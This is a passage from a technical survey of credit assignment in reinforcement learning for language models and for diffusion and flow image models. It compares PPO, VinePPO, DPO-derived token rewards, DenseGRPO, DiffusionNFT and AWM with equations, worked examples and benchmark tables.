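These errors can be large. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value networks gave biased predictions on math problems and barely beat chance when ranking alternative next steps. *TPPO* (2026) also finds that these networks track token-to-token changes in value poorly. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one attempted remedy, VAPO, which pretrains the value network and uses one $\lambda$ to train that network and another to train the policy.

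### Values from partial answers

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. It restarts the language model from the end of each reasoning step, generates $K$ continuations and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R(\eta_j),$$

where $\eta_j$ is the $j$-th continuation from $s$. The advantage of a reasoning step is the change in this average, and every token in the step receives it. The continuations serve only to estimate values and don't enter the policy update themselves. *Segment Policy Optimization*, the method of Guo and colleagues, applies the same idea at the boundaries of its segments.

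For any $K$, the estimate is right on average, but it can be noisy. With nine continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17, and the standard error of the difference between two such estimates is 0.24. A step that changes nothing could therefore easily appear to have an advantage of +0.2. Halving this noise takes four times as many continuations. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that feeding the text back in may not reproduce the exact internal state the model originally continued from.

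Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on MATH and GSM8K. They first tuned PPO extensively, then gave VinePPO the same settings and changed only the advantage estimates. VinePPO consistently scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each iteration was generally slower because of the extra sampling, but VinePPO reached the baselines' best results in as little as a third of the time. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests it learned less from accidental features of the training answers.

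This is strong evidence for better credit assignment, since the settings, if anything, favored PPO. It also suggests that GRPO can match PPO because the value network GRPO discards provided little useful information.

### Process rewards

A **process reward** is a score for an intermediate step, based for example on whether a line of a proof is correct. The labels for training a process reward model can come from people or from how often continuations sampled from a step succeed. Training this model takes extra resources, and it may not transfer to other tasks.

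A line that only restates the problem can earn a high process reward for being correct without changing the value, which is the chance of success. Adding process rewards to the final reward can also change which answers score highest. If every correct line earns 0.1, a correct ten-line proof earns 0.5 more than a correct five-line proof. VinePPO avoids this because it redistributes credit for a given reward without adding to it.

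### Token values from whole-answer preferences

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one was preferred, without a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred answer $y^w$ and a rejected answer $y^l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right),$$

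where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The original derivation treats the whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that the same loss also follows from the token-level framing.

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under this objective. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the corresponding value of choosing token $a$ in state $s$. Two standard relations hold:

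$$\pi^*(a_k\mid s_k)=e^{(Q^*(s_k,a_k)-V^*(s_k))/\beta},\qquad Q^*(s_k,a_k)=r(s_k,a_k)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)+V^*(s_{k+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first relation and substituting the second gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}=r(s_k,a_k)+V^*(s_{k+1})-V^*(s_k).$$

The right side is the token's advantage under the optimal policy. Summing these advantages over a whole answer cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $V^*(x)$. The preferred and rejected answers share the prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels when the two are compared, which gives the DPO loss. A model that fits the preferences perfectly therefore contains an advantage for every token, even though people compared only whole answers.

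In the earlier two-token example, only "AB" earns a reward of 1. Suppose the reference picks A or B with equal probability each time and $\beta=0.5$. Because the only reward comes at the end, $V^*(s)$ equals $\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{R/\beta}\mid s]$, which is 0.48 for the prompt and 0.72 after an A. In the answer "AB", the tokens get +0.24 and +0.28. In the failed answer "AA", they get +0.24 and −0.72, so the first A still gets credit for being the right start.

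These values describe the best policy under the KL penalty, whereas VinePPO's describe the current policy. With limited data, the split among tokens also depends on how the network generalizes. Rafailov and colleagues give only a qualitative test, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They changed a correct summary of a job offer to give the wrong salary and position. The token scores changed mainly at those two errors.

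Rafailov and colleagues also searched for likely answers under the DPO model, which in theory amounts to searching for high reward. Keeping five candidate answers during the search raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries grew much longer and the win rate fell, which they attribute to over-optimizing an imperfect reward.

### Rewarding every token

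*DPO Meets PPO* turns these token scores into rewards. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model, then runs PPO with a reward of $\beta_1\log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token, along with the usual KL penalty. A small reward model adds a score for the whole answer at the end.

The paper argues that token rewards shorten the search, assuming that each token's reward is its log-probability under a very good model. With a vocabulary of size $A$, a learner that receives only total scores must try all $A^H$ answers of length $H$, but token rewards let it discard every answer with a bad opening. If the good model gives some answer a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$ attempts are enough. For two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi=1$, that is four attempts instead of eight. In practice, though, the token rewards come from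 a DPO model that may be wrong.

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and varied where the reward arrives. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which language models judge the answers. The scores are percentage win rates, adjusted for answer length or style.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO: reward model's score at the end | 19.5 | 16.2 |
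| RTO's reward, all at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO's reward, at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's reward, at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| DPO rewards at each token, with their sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the last row, subtracting the sum makes the total reward for an answer equal to the small reward model's score, so the DPO model affects only when the reward arrives. This version performed about as well as full RTO, so most of the gain comes from earlier feedback and little from a better judgment of the whole answer. RTO also matched ordinary PPO with about an eighth of the data.

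### Does finer credit help language models?

Uniform credit is appealing because it needs no value network or extra continuations, and its errors cancel with enough samples. In experiments by Samineni and colleagues, PPO scored within two points of GRPO on GSM8K. If PPO's value networks are as poor as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, we can learn little from this comparison about the benefit of accurate values.

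VinePPO and RTO are better tests because each includes a comparison in which the reward for a whole answer stays the same. Finer credit helped in both, but neither shows that it is always worth the extra compute. Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long, and the same compute could instead produce a larger number of complete answers, which would make uniform credit less noisy. Researchers are also looking for estimates that need less compute. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe GRPO-λ, which uses token log-probabilities instead of a value network to spread credit over time.

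### Why denoising steps differ

Early denoising steps mostly fix an image's composition, while late steps fix its details. The reason lies in how noise covers an image. Any image is a sum of patterns with different spatial frequencies $k$. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high ones carry edges and texture. In natural images the power falls with frequency, roughly as $|k|^{-\alpha}$, but the noise has equal power at all frequencies. At noise level $s=t/T$, where $x_t$ mixes image and noise in shares of $1-s$ and $s$, the ratio of signal to noise is therefore

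$$\mathrm{SNR}_s(k)=\Big(\frac{1-s}{s}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, the signal at frequency $k$ becomes as strong as the noise when the noise level $s$ falls to $1/(1+|k|)$. A broad pattern with $k=0.1$ reaches this point at $s=0.91$, near the start of sampling, and a fine pattern with $k=10$ reaches it at $s=0.09$, near the end. Sampling therefore largely settles the position of a bicycle long before the texture of its tires.

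The four-step example also applies to denoising, with noisy images as the states. Steps that lead to the same finished image share its reward, but the noisy images along the way differ in value. *DIA* (2026), which trains diffusion models for robot control, proves that the policy gradient stays exact when each step's advantage is the change in value between successive noisy states. Estimating those values is again the difficulty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) learns them with a network, as PPO does for text.

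### Stepwise-Flow-GRPO

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* estimates progress with the existing reward model. At each noisy image $x_t$, its method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, predicts the finished image with five quick ODE steps and scores the prediction. The gain of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ is the change in this score,

$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t=r_0-r_T,$$

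where $r_0$ is the score of the actual finished image. If the predicted images score 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the gains are −0.2, +0.3 and +0.3, so a step that makes things worse gets negative credit even if the image turns out well.

All images in a group start from the same noise. The method normalizes all the gains in the group with a single mean and standard deviation, so steps with larger gains, mostly the early ones, keep their larger influence. Normalizing each step separately slowed training but led to similar final rewards.

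In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO learned faster than Flow-GRPO with all the reward models tried and ended with a clearly higher reward in three of four settings. Generating and scoring images took 1.8 to 3.8 times as long per iteration, but training needed few enough iterations to finish 20–40% sooner. The effect on final quality was smaller. After training on PickScore, a model of human preferences, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 71% on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 68% at the usual guidance strength, and both scored 60% without guidance.

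A longer run, trained on GenEval's own checker for 400 GPU hours, reached 87%. The paper compares this with 72% for Flow-GRPO, but Liu and colleagues reported 95% for their own Flow-GRPO run, so the comparison is evidence of faster training at most. The stability benefit may be larger. When the reward combined legible text with PickScore, Flow-GRPO diverged after about 500 steps, while the stepwise version kept improving.

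### DenseGRPO

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DENSEGRPO*, use nearly the same gain but take more care over the prediction. Their method runs the ODE sampler from $x_t$ through all the remaining steps and scores the resulting image. Full completion took 19 GPU hours for 20 training steps, compared with 11 hours for a one-step prediction, but gave better results for the same training time. With one-step predictions, the method did worse than Flow-GRPO. Reward models learn from clean images, so they are less reliable on the crude images that a one-step prediction produces. (The stepwise paper's own tests conflict on this point. Its main text reports that one to three steps degrade training, but its appendix finds similar results with two, five and eight.)

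The gains also revealed a problem with the sampler. At Flow-GRPO's usual noise setting, nearly every image lost reward in one of the last steps, so exploration there produced hardly any good examples. DenseGRPO therefore adjusts the noise for each step separately, raising it while positive and negative gains are about equally common and lowering it otherwise.

| Reward used in training | Flow-GRPO | DenseGRPO |
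|---|---|---|
| GenEval accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy of text in images | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 |

Only part of the improvement comes from the noise adjustment, since DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore with the old noise setting. However, DenseGRPO scored lower than Flow-GRPO in all three tasks on DeQA, a separate measure of image quality, for example 4.06 versus 4.22 after training on PickScore. Deng and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking in some tasks. Other measures were higher in the PickScore run, including a predictor of aesthetic quality.

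One of their control experiments credits each step with the predicted score after it, $r_{t-1}$, instead of the gain, and this also beat Flow-GRPO. The predicted score stands in for the final reward but leaves out the random effects of later steps, so it may help just by reducing noise.

### E-GRPO

*E-GRPO*, by Zhang and colleagues, changes the sampling so that a finished image's reward reflects a single random step. The images in a group share the same deterministic path up to a chosen step, draw different noise at that step, and then continue with ODE sampling. Any difference in reward within the group must come from that draw. The reward model scores only finished images, so the method needs no intermediate predictions.

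E-GRPO chooses steps by **entropy**, which measures how spread out the possible next images are. For a Gaussian step with noise variance $\sigma_t^2h$ in $d$ dimensions, the entropy is $\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2h)$. Late steps have low entropy, so E-GRPO merges several consecutive ones into a longer step, just long enough for its entropy to reach a fixed threshold. The formula depends only on the noise schedule, so it gives the same values for every prompt and doesn't measure how much a step affects the reward.

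Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with 16 sampling steps and HPSv2.1 as the reward. Training on the first eight steps gave a score of 0.391, compared with 0.370 for the first four, 0.366 for all 16 and 0.357 for the last eight. A fixed merge of two steps scored 0.382, but a fixed merge of six scored only 0.337, perhaps because a single draw then changes too much at once.

Other methods came close. GranularGRPO, which also compares branches from individual steps, scored 0.385, and TempFlow-GRPO, which gives noisier steps more weight, scored 0.382. DanceGRPO, which gives every step equal credit, scored 0.353. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a related method, TreeGRPO, that arranges denoising paths in a tree and trains 2.4 times faster while maintaining alignment quality.

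Assigning credit more precisely doesn't correct a flawed reward. When E-GRPO trained a model on HPSv2.1 alone, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.388 to 0.355. Training on both HPSv2.1 and CLIP raised the CLIP score to 0.401 and lowered the HPSv2.1 score only to 0.382. *ReCAST* (2026) handles several rewards by weighting each one differently across the denoising steps.

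### When rewards for progress change the objective

Rewarding intermediate steps is safe if the extra rewards cancel over the whole episode. **Potential-based shaping** makes them cancel. A designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and adds its change to each step's reward:

$$r'(s_k,a_k)=r(s_k,a_k)+\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k).$$

Summed over an episode of $H$ steps, all the intermediate potentials drop out:

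$$\sum_{k=1}^{H}r'(s_k,a_k)=R+\Phi(s_{H+1})-\Phi(s_1).$$

If every finished output has zero potential, the new total is $R-\Phi(s_1)$. The policy doesn't control the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to Ng and colleagues (1999).

The last row of RTO's results fits this identity exactly. The potential of a partial answer is the sum of its DPO rewards so far, and the subtraction at the end resets the potential to zero. Shaping helps because the value network is imperfect and the potential already contains some of what the network would otherwise have to learn. If PPO used exact values, shaping wouldn't help, because each value would shift by $-\Phi(s)$ and the advantages would stay the same.

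For images, let $\Phi(x_t)=r_t$, the score of the predicted image, for every state except the finished image, where $\Phi=0$. The shaped rewards are then the gains $g_t$. If each step were rewarded with its predicted score instead, the intermediate scores would not cancel. Suppose two images start from the same noise, with a predicted score of 0.2. One scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and finally 0.9, and the other scores 0.8 at all four steps. The first image ends with the higher score, but its raw scores add up to only 2.4, against 3.2 for the second, while its gains add up to 0.7, against 0.6.

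The identity applies to the total gain, but the two gain-based methods credit each step only with its own gain. Suppose a predicted score starts at 0.5. One choice lowers it to 0.4 but leads to a final score of 0.9, while another raises it to 0.6 but leads to 0.7. The first choice is better because its total gain is +0.4, compared with +0.2 for the second. But training favors the second because its immediate gain is +0.1, compared with −0.1 for the first. The stepwise paper defends this greedy rule with a theorem that requires the gains to diminish in a particular way, but it doesn't verify that its rewards meet this condition.

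Errors in the predicted scores cause a similar problem. If the reward model overrates a noisy state by 0.2, the step into that state gets 0.2 too much credit and the step out gets 0.2 too little. These errors cancel in the total, but training still makes the overrated state more common. The extra 0.2 encourages the policy to enter the state, and the later loss of 0.2 doesn't discourage it from entering. Every possible step out loses the same 0.2, so on average the loss doesn't change which one the policy prefers either.

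Both problems disappear if the predicted score equals the state's true value, as *DIA* assumes. But a single ODE completion gives the score of one deterministic ending, which can differ from the average over the random endings used in training. Crediting each step with all later gains would also remove the bias, since those gains sum to the final score minus $r_t$, but it would bring back the noise from later steps. A compromise that weights later gains by powers of 0.95 gave no significant improvement in the stepwise paper.

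DenseGRPO also distorts credit by normalizing each step separately. If gains vary by 0.2 early and by 0.02 near the end, dividing by these numbers makes a unit of late gain count ten times as much as a unit of early gain. The adjusted gains then no longer add up to the improvement in the final score. This may contribute to DenseGRPO's lower DeQA scores, but stronger optimization of an imperfect reward may also contribute, and Deng and colleagues' experiments don't separate the two.

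## Can diffusion and flow models be trained without treating denoising steps as actions?

Diffusion and flow models can be trained without treating denoising steps as actions, and methods that do this mostly train faster than Flow-GRPO. These methods treat the finished image $x_0$ as the action, as did the reward-weighted regression that DDPO outperformed in 2023. They add fresh noise to the image and train the network to remove it, and the reward sets the direction and size of the update.

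### Adding noise to finished images

Forward-process methods apply a flow model's original training procedure to images the model generated. They blend each image with fresh noise $\epsilon$ at noise level $s$, $x_t=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,\epsilon$, and train the network to predict the velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$. The fresh noise is independent of the $x_T$ the sampler started from, so training needs only the finished image and its reward.

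Denoising steps no longer need probabilities, so any sampler can be used, including fast ODE samplers. Training can also use fewer noise levels than sampling has steps. *Advantage Weighted Matching* gives the example of 20 sampling steps and 4 training levels. All noise levels of an image share its reward, so the designer no longer assigns credit to individual steps and only chooses the weight $w(s)$ for each noise level.

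*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another advantage of training on the forward process. At least in theory, it preserves the match between the network's velocity and its distribution of noisy images, which training on denoising steps can break. Switching between SDE and ODE sampling depends on this match.

### DiffusionNFT step by step

NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. In each round, the old model generates a group of images for every prompt. The method converts each image's raw reward $R$ into a number between 0 and 1,

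$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{R-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{Z},-1,1\Big),$$

where the mean is over the group and $Z$ is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards. An average image gets $r=0.5$.

The method then treats $r$ as the probability that the image belongs to a positive set rather than a negative one. This split defines two distributions, one proportional to $r\,\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the other to $(1-r)\,\pi_{\text{old}}$, but the method never actually assigns an image to either set.

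Each distribution has its own ideal velocity field. At a noisy image $x_t$, the ideal velocity is the average of $v$ over all the finished images that could lie behind $x_t$. The old model's images are a mixture of the two sets, so its velocity is a mixture too:

$$v_{\text{old}}=\alpha\,v^{+}+(1-\alpha)\,v^{-},$$

where $\alpha$ is the positive share of the images that could lie behind $x_t$. The three velocities therefore lie on one line, and moving away from $v^-$ is the same as moving toward $v^+$.

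Training two extra networks for $v^+$ and $v^-$ would be expensive. DiffusionNFT instead defines both through the network in training, $v_\theta$. In the compact notation of *DiffusionART* (2026), with $\beta$ now a step-size setting and not a KL coefficient, they are

$$v_\theta^{\pm}=v_{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}),$$

and the loss is

$$L=\mathbb E\big[\,r\,\|v_\theta^{+}-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^{-}-v\|^2\,\big].$$

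Training moves $v_\theta^+$ toward the velocity of each good image and the mirrored prediction $v_\theta^-$ toward the velocity of each bad one. The update from a bad image therefore moves $v_\theta$ in the opposite direction. With unlimited data, the loss reaches its minimum at $v_{\text{old}}+\tfrac{2\alpha}{\beta}(v^+-v_{\text{old}})$.

In a one-pixel example, the good image is 1, with $r=1$, and the bad image is 0, with $r=0$. At noise level $s=0.5$, the network receives $x_t=0.5$. The velocity is $(x_t-x_0)/s$, which is −1 for the good image and +1 for the bad one. If a quarter of the images that could have produced this $x_t$ are good, the average velocity is $v_{\text{old}}=0.5$. With $\beta=1$, the loss is $0.25(v_\theta+1)^2+0.75\,v_\theta^2$, and its minimum is at −0.25. The sampler steps against the velocity, so lowering it from 0.5 to −0.25 moves the pixel toward 1. With $\beta=0.1$,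 the minimum is at −7, far beyond the good image's velocity of −1. A smaller $\beta$ therefore makes the update more aggressive, though the network takes only a small step toward the minimum in each round.

Expanding the squares gives a simpler view of the loss:

$$L=\mathbb E\big[\beta^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\cdot(v-v_{\text{old}})\big]+\text{const}.$$

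The factor $2r-1$ is the clipped advantage. The first term keeps the network near the old model, and the second moves it toward the velocities of good images and away from those of bad ones. In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) find the same two parts, a term that pulls toward a reference and a reward term, in the gradients of Flow-GRPO and several other methods.

At the end of each round, the old model moves part of the way toward the new one. Replacing it completely made training progress quickly at first and then collapse, while keeping 90% of it made training slow. Zheng and colleagues start with full replacement and gradually raise the share they keep to 50%. The method doesn't use importance ratios.

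### Why training needs the bad images

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative term, rewards collapsed almost instantly. They contrast this with language models, where fine-tuning on good answers alone is a strong baseline. The collapse also contrasts with Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, where training on only the best image of each group improved the model.

If $v_{\text{old}}$ were exactly the average velocity of the old model's images, the positive term alone would point the right way on average, like a policy gradient without a baseline, so the expected direction of the update can't be the whole problem. But a real network is inexact, and a sampler with few steps adds more errors. One possible explanation, which Zheng and colleagues don't test, is that positive weights train the network on those errors in every round, whereas signed weights average roughly zero for each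 prompt, so errors shared by good and bad images largely cancel.

### DiffusionNFT against Flow-GRPO

Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance, which lowered its starting GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.24. DiffusionNFT raised the score to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations. The published Flow-GRPO model, which uses guidance, scores 0.95 after more than 5,000 iterations. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time.

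The final scores differ less than the number of iterations needed, so DiffusionNFT's main benefit is speed. When Flow-GRPO also started without guidance, it reached 0.97 on GenEval after 4,000 iterations. For the accuracy of text in images, it reached 0.96 after 1,000 iterations, while DiffusionNFT reached 0.97 after 150.

Images from ODE samplers worked better as training data than images from SDE samplers, especially when the reward was PickScore, which is sensitive to noise. Training was more stable with more weight on high noise levels, and it collapsed with a weight of $1-s$, which favors low noise levels.

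### DDPO as score matching with noisy targets

*Advantage Weighted Matching* offers a reason why training on denoising steps is slow. Its argument concerns the score $\nabla\log p(x_t)$, the direction in which a noisy image $x_t$ becomes more probable. A diffusion network can learn the score by **denoising score matching**, which uses a target, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$, that points from the noisy image toward the clean image $x_0$.

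The first theorem states that maximizing DDPO's step log-likelihood has the same solution as score matching with the target $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$, which points back toward the still-noisy image $x_{t-1}$. The proof uses a known result about reversing diffusions, that the pair $(x_{t-1},x_t)$ has the same joint distribution whether the process adds noise or removes it. One can therefore analyze DDPO's pairs as if they came from the forward process, where $x_t$ given $x_{t-1}$ is Gaussian. Writing out the noisy target and rearranging it gives the same squared distance as DDPO's log-likelihood.

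For a given $x_t$, both targets average to the true score, so they lead to the same ideal network. Their variances differ. If $x_t$ has noise level $s$ and $x_{t-1}$ has noise level $s'$, the second theorem states that the noisy target has an extra variance in every pixel of

$$\kappa=\frac{(1-s)^2s'^2}{s^2\big(s^2(1-s')^2-s'^2(1-s)^2\big)}.$$

For a step from 0.5 to 0.4, $\kappa=3.2$. If the remaining uncertainty about a pixel of $x_0$ has a standard deviation of 0.3, the clean target has a variance of 0.36 and the noisy target 3.56, about ten times as much. A shorter step, from 0.5 to 0.475, raises $\kappa$ to 18. The policy gradient gives each short step less weight, so the noise of the whole update doesn't grow without limit as steps get shorter.

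To test the effect, the paper trained image models from scratch on the standard datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64. With noisy targets, the models improved but took much longer to reach a given quality. These results support the variance argument, but the tests involved no rewards, so they don't measure how much the variance matters in reinforcement learning.

The theorem also describes an idealized DDPO, with no errors from finite steps and the full amount of noise in the reverse process, which corresponds to $a=\sqrt2$ in Flow-GRPO's schedule. At Flow-GRPO's usual $a=0.7$, the sampler adds about a quarter of that variance, and pairs of successive images no longer have exactly the joint distribution that the proof requires.

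### The replacement loss

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) goes back to the clean target. It measures how well the network denoises a generated image,

$$\ell_\theta(x_0)=\mathbb E_{s,\epsilon}\big[w(s)\,\|v_\theta(x_t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2\big],$$

and uses $-\ell_\theta$ in place of the image's log-likelihood. The importance ratio becomes $e^{\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_\theta}$. With fresh samples, the gradient of the policy objective is

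$$-A\,\nabla\ell_\theta(x_0),$$

where $A$ is the image's advantage. For a good image, this is ordinary diffusion training. For a bad one, the sign flips, and the network moves away from the image's velocity. A penalty on $\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ limits the change.

At the start of a round, when $v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}$, AWM and DiffusionNFT both push the network in the direction $A\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$, apart from scaling and weights. They differ once the network has moved. AWM's loss for a bad image keeps falling as $v_\theta$ moves further from $v$, so training relies on the penalty and small steps. DiffusionNFT's loss contains the positive term $\beta^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{old}}\|^2$ for every image, so it always has a minimum.

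*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* connects both methods to Flow-GRPO. All three estimate how the expected reward changes when a noisy image shifts slightly. Flow-GRPO estimates this from the random noise in each step, while the forward-process methods use $A\,(v-v_{\text{old}})$, which varies less. The paper attributes the speed difference to this lower variance and reports supporting experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image.

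AWM reached 0.985 on GenEval, and it matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 with about one-sixteenth of the GPU time. An earlier version used an SDE sampler and guidance, as Flow-GRPO does, and was still eight times faster than Flow-GRPO.

### Separating loss, likelihood and sampler

DiffusionNFT and AWM differ from Flow-GRPO in several ways. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varies three of them separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

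One is the loss, which can be EPG, PEPG, PAR or GRPO. EPG is a plain policy gradient that subtracts the group's average reward, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. PEPG adds a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the images. PAR uses least squares to fit the logarithm of the importance ratio to the advantage.

The study also compared two ways of estimating likelihood. The trajectory estimate adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps and requires an SDE sampler. The ELBO estimate is AWM's $-\ell_\theta$, which needs only the finished image. The study also compared SDE sampling, with 40 steps by default, and ODE sampling, with 10. GenEval was the only training reward, so PickScore and ImageReward test the model on metrics it wasn't trained to improve.

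| Loss | Likelihood | Sampler | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 | 0.83 |
| EPG | Trajectory | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 | 1.15 |
| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 | 0.75 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 | 1.19 |
| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 | 1.35 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 | 1.26 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 | 1.16 |
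| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 | 1.03 |

The table only partly supports Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the ELBO estimate is the dominant factor and that the loss matters little. With ELBO and ODE sampling, all four losses end within 0.02 of each other. But only EPG allows a direct comparison of the two likelihood estimates, and with SDE sampling and no guidance, the trajectory estimate scored slightly higher on GenEval, 0.92 against 0.90. With guidance, the trajectory estimate beat the ELBO run with SDE sampling on all three measures.

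With ELBO and SDE sampling, changing the loss made a larger difference, as replacing EPG with PEPG raised GenEval from 0.90 to 0.96. The EPG run was the only one that needed gradient clipping to stay stable, so its low score may reflect that instability more than the likelihood estimate. Most of these scores come from single runs. Three repeated runs of PEPG and PAR with ODE sampling varied by about 0.01.

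### Where the speed comes from

The main argument for the ELBO estimate is faster training. Choi and colleagues report that training with it reached 0.95 on GenEval 4.68 times faster than Flow-GRPO when they used ODE sampling, but only 1.24 times faster when they used SDE sampling.

| Method | Sampler | GPU hours to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | SDE, 10 steps with guidance | 423 |
| EPG, trajectory | SDE | 750 (reached 0.93) |
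| ELBO | SDE, 40 steps | about 340 (implied by the 1.24) |
| PEPG, ELBO | ODE, 10 steps | 90 |
| PAR, ELBO | ODE, 10 steps | 102 |

Switching from SDE to ODE sampling accounts for a factor of about 3.8. The two samplers needed a similar number of training prompts, but the SDE sampler took four times as many steps per image. So most of the measured gain over Flow-GRPO comes from taking fewer steps per image. The ELBO estimate makes the switch to ODE sampling possible, because the trajectory estimate doesn't work with an ODE sampler.

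The ELBO estimate on its own probably speeds up training by more than the factor of 1.24. Flow-GRPO ran the network 20 times per image, twice for each of its 10 steps because of guidance, while the ELBO run with SDE sampling ran it 40 times and still finished sooner. The study's own trajectory run is a closer comparison. If that run also used the default 40 steps, changing the estimate alone cut the time from 750 hours to about 340, a factor of at least 2.2.

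Choi and colleagues also compute the loss at the same noise levels as the sampler's steps, so using 40 sampling steps also increases the training work. The early AWM version sampled with 20 SDE steps but trained at only four noise levels. This may be why it was eight times faster than Flow-GRPO without using an ODE sampler.

The benefit more likely comes from a less noisy training signal, as the variance theorems predict, and the freedom to use a fast sampler than from a more accurate likelihood. A strict bound on the log-likelihood requires the weight $w(s)=(1-s)/s$, but of the six estimators Choi and colleagues tested, only the two with this weight failed to train stably and perform well. AWM also works better with $w(s)=1$ or $w(s)=s$. Choi and colleagues even recommend estimating the ELBO from a single noise level, which gives a very rough likelihood.

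### Why the published scores disagree

When Choi and colleagues reran AWM and DiffusionNFT, AWM scored 0.89 on GenEval, compared with 0.985 in its own paper, and DiffusionNFT scored 0.95 instead of 0.98. The speed claims differ even more. Choi and colleagues describe their method as 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. Those figures imply that DiffusionNFT is about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, which is below the 3 to 25 times that Zheng and colleagues report.

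The two AWM runs differ in several ways:

| Setting | AWM's own final version | Rerun by Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | SA-Solver with some noise, 14 steps | ODE, 14 steps |
| Weight $w(s)$ | $s$ | 1, as they describe AWM |
| Noise levels per estimate | 6 | 1, as they describe AWM |
| Guidance in training | None | None |

Training length is a more likely cause than the sampler, since AWM's own tests found little difference between ODE and SDE sampling. The rerun lasted 200 rounds, compared with 500 for DiffusionNFT and 360 for Choi and colleagues' own method. It did worst at matching colors to the right objects, scoring 0.59, barely above the untrained model's 0.52, whereas AWM's own paper reports 0.94. This seems more likely to reflect unfinished training than a limit of the method, but the published details aren't enough to be sure.

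*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists scores of 0.95 for both Flow-GRPO and AWM and 0.96 for DiffusionNFT, most likely on GenEval. If these are GenEval scores, the three methods reach nearly the same final accuracy, and the benchmark can no longer separate them well.

### Models that need only a few steps

Fast generators are another test of the sampling explanation. Developers can train a model to generate a sample in one to four steps instead of the usual dozens. Sampling then takes little compute for every method, so if the explanation is right, forward-process training should lose part of its advantage.

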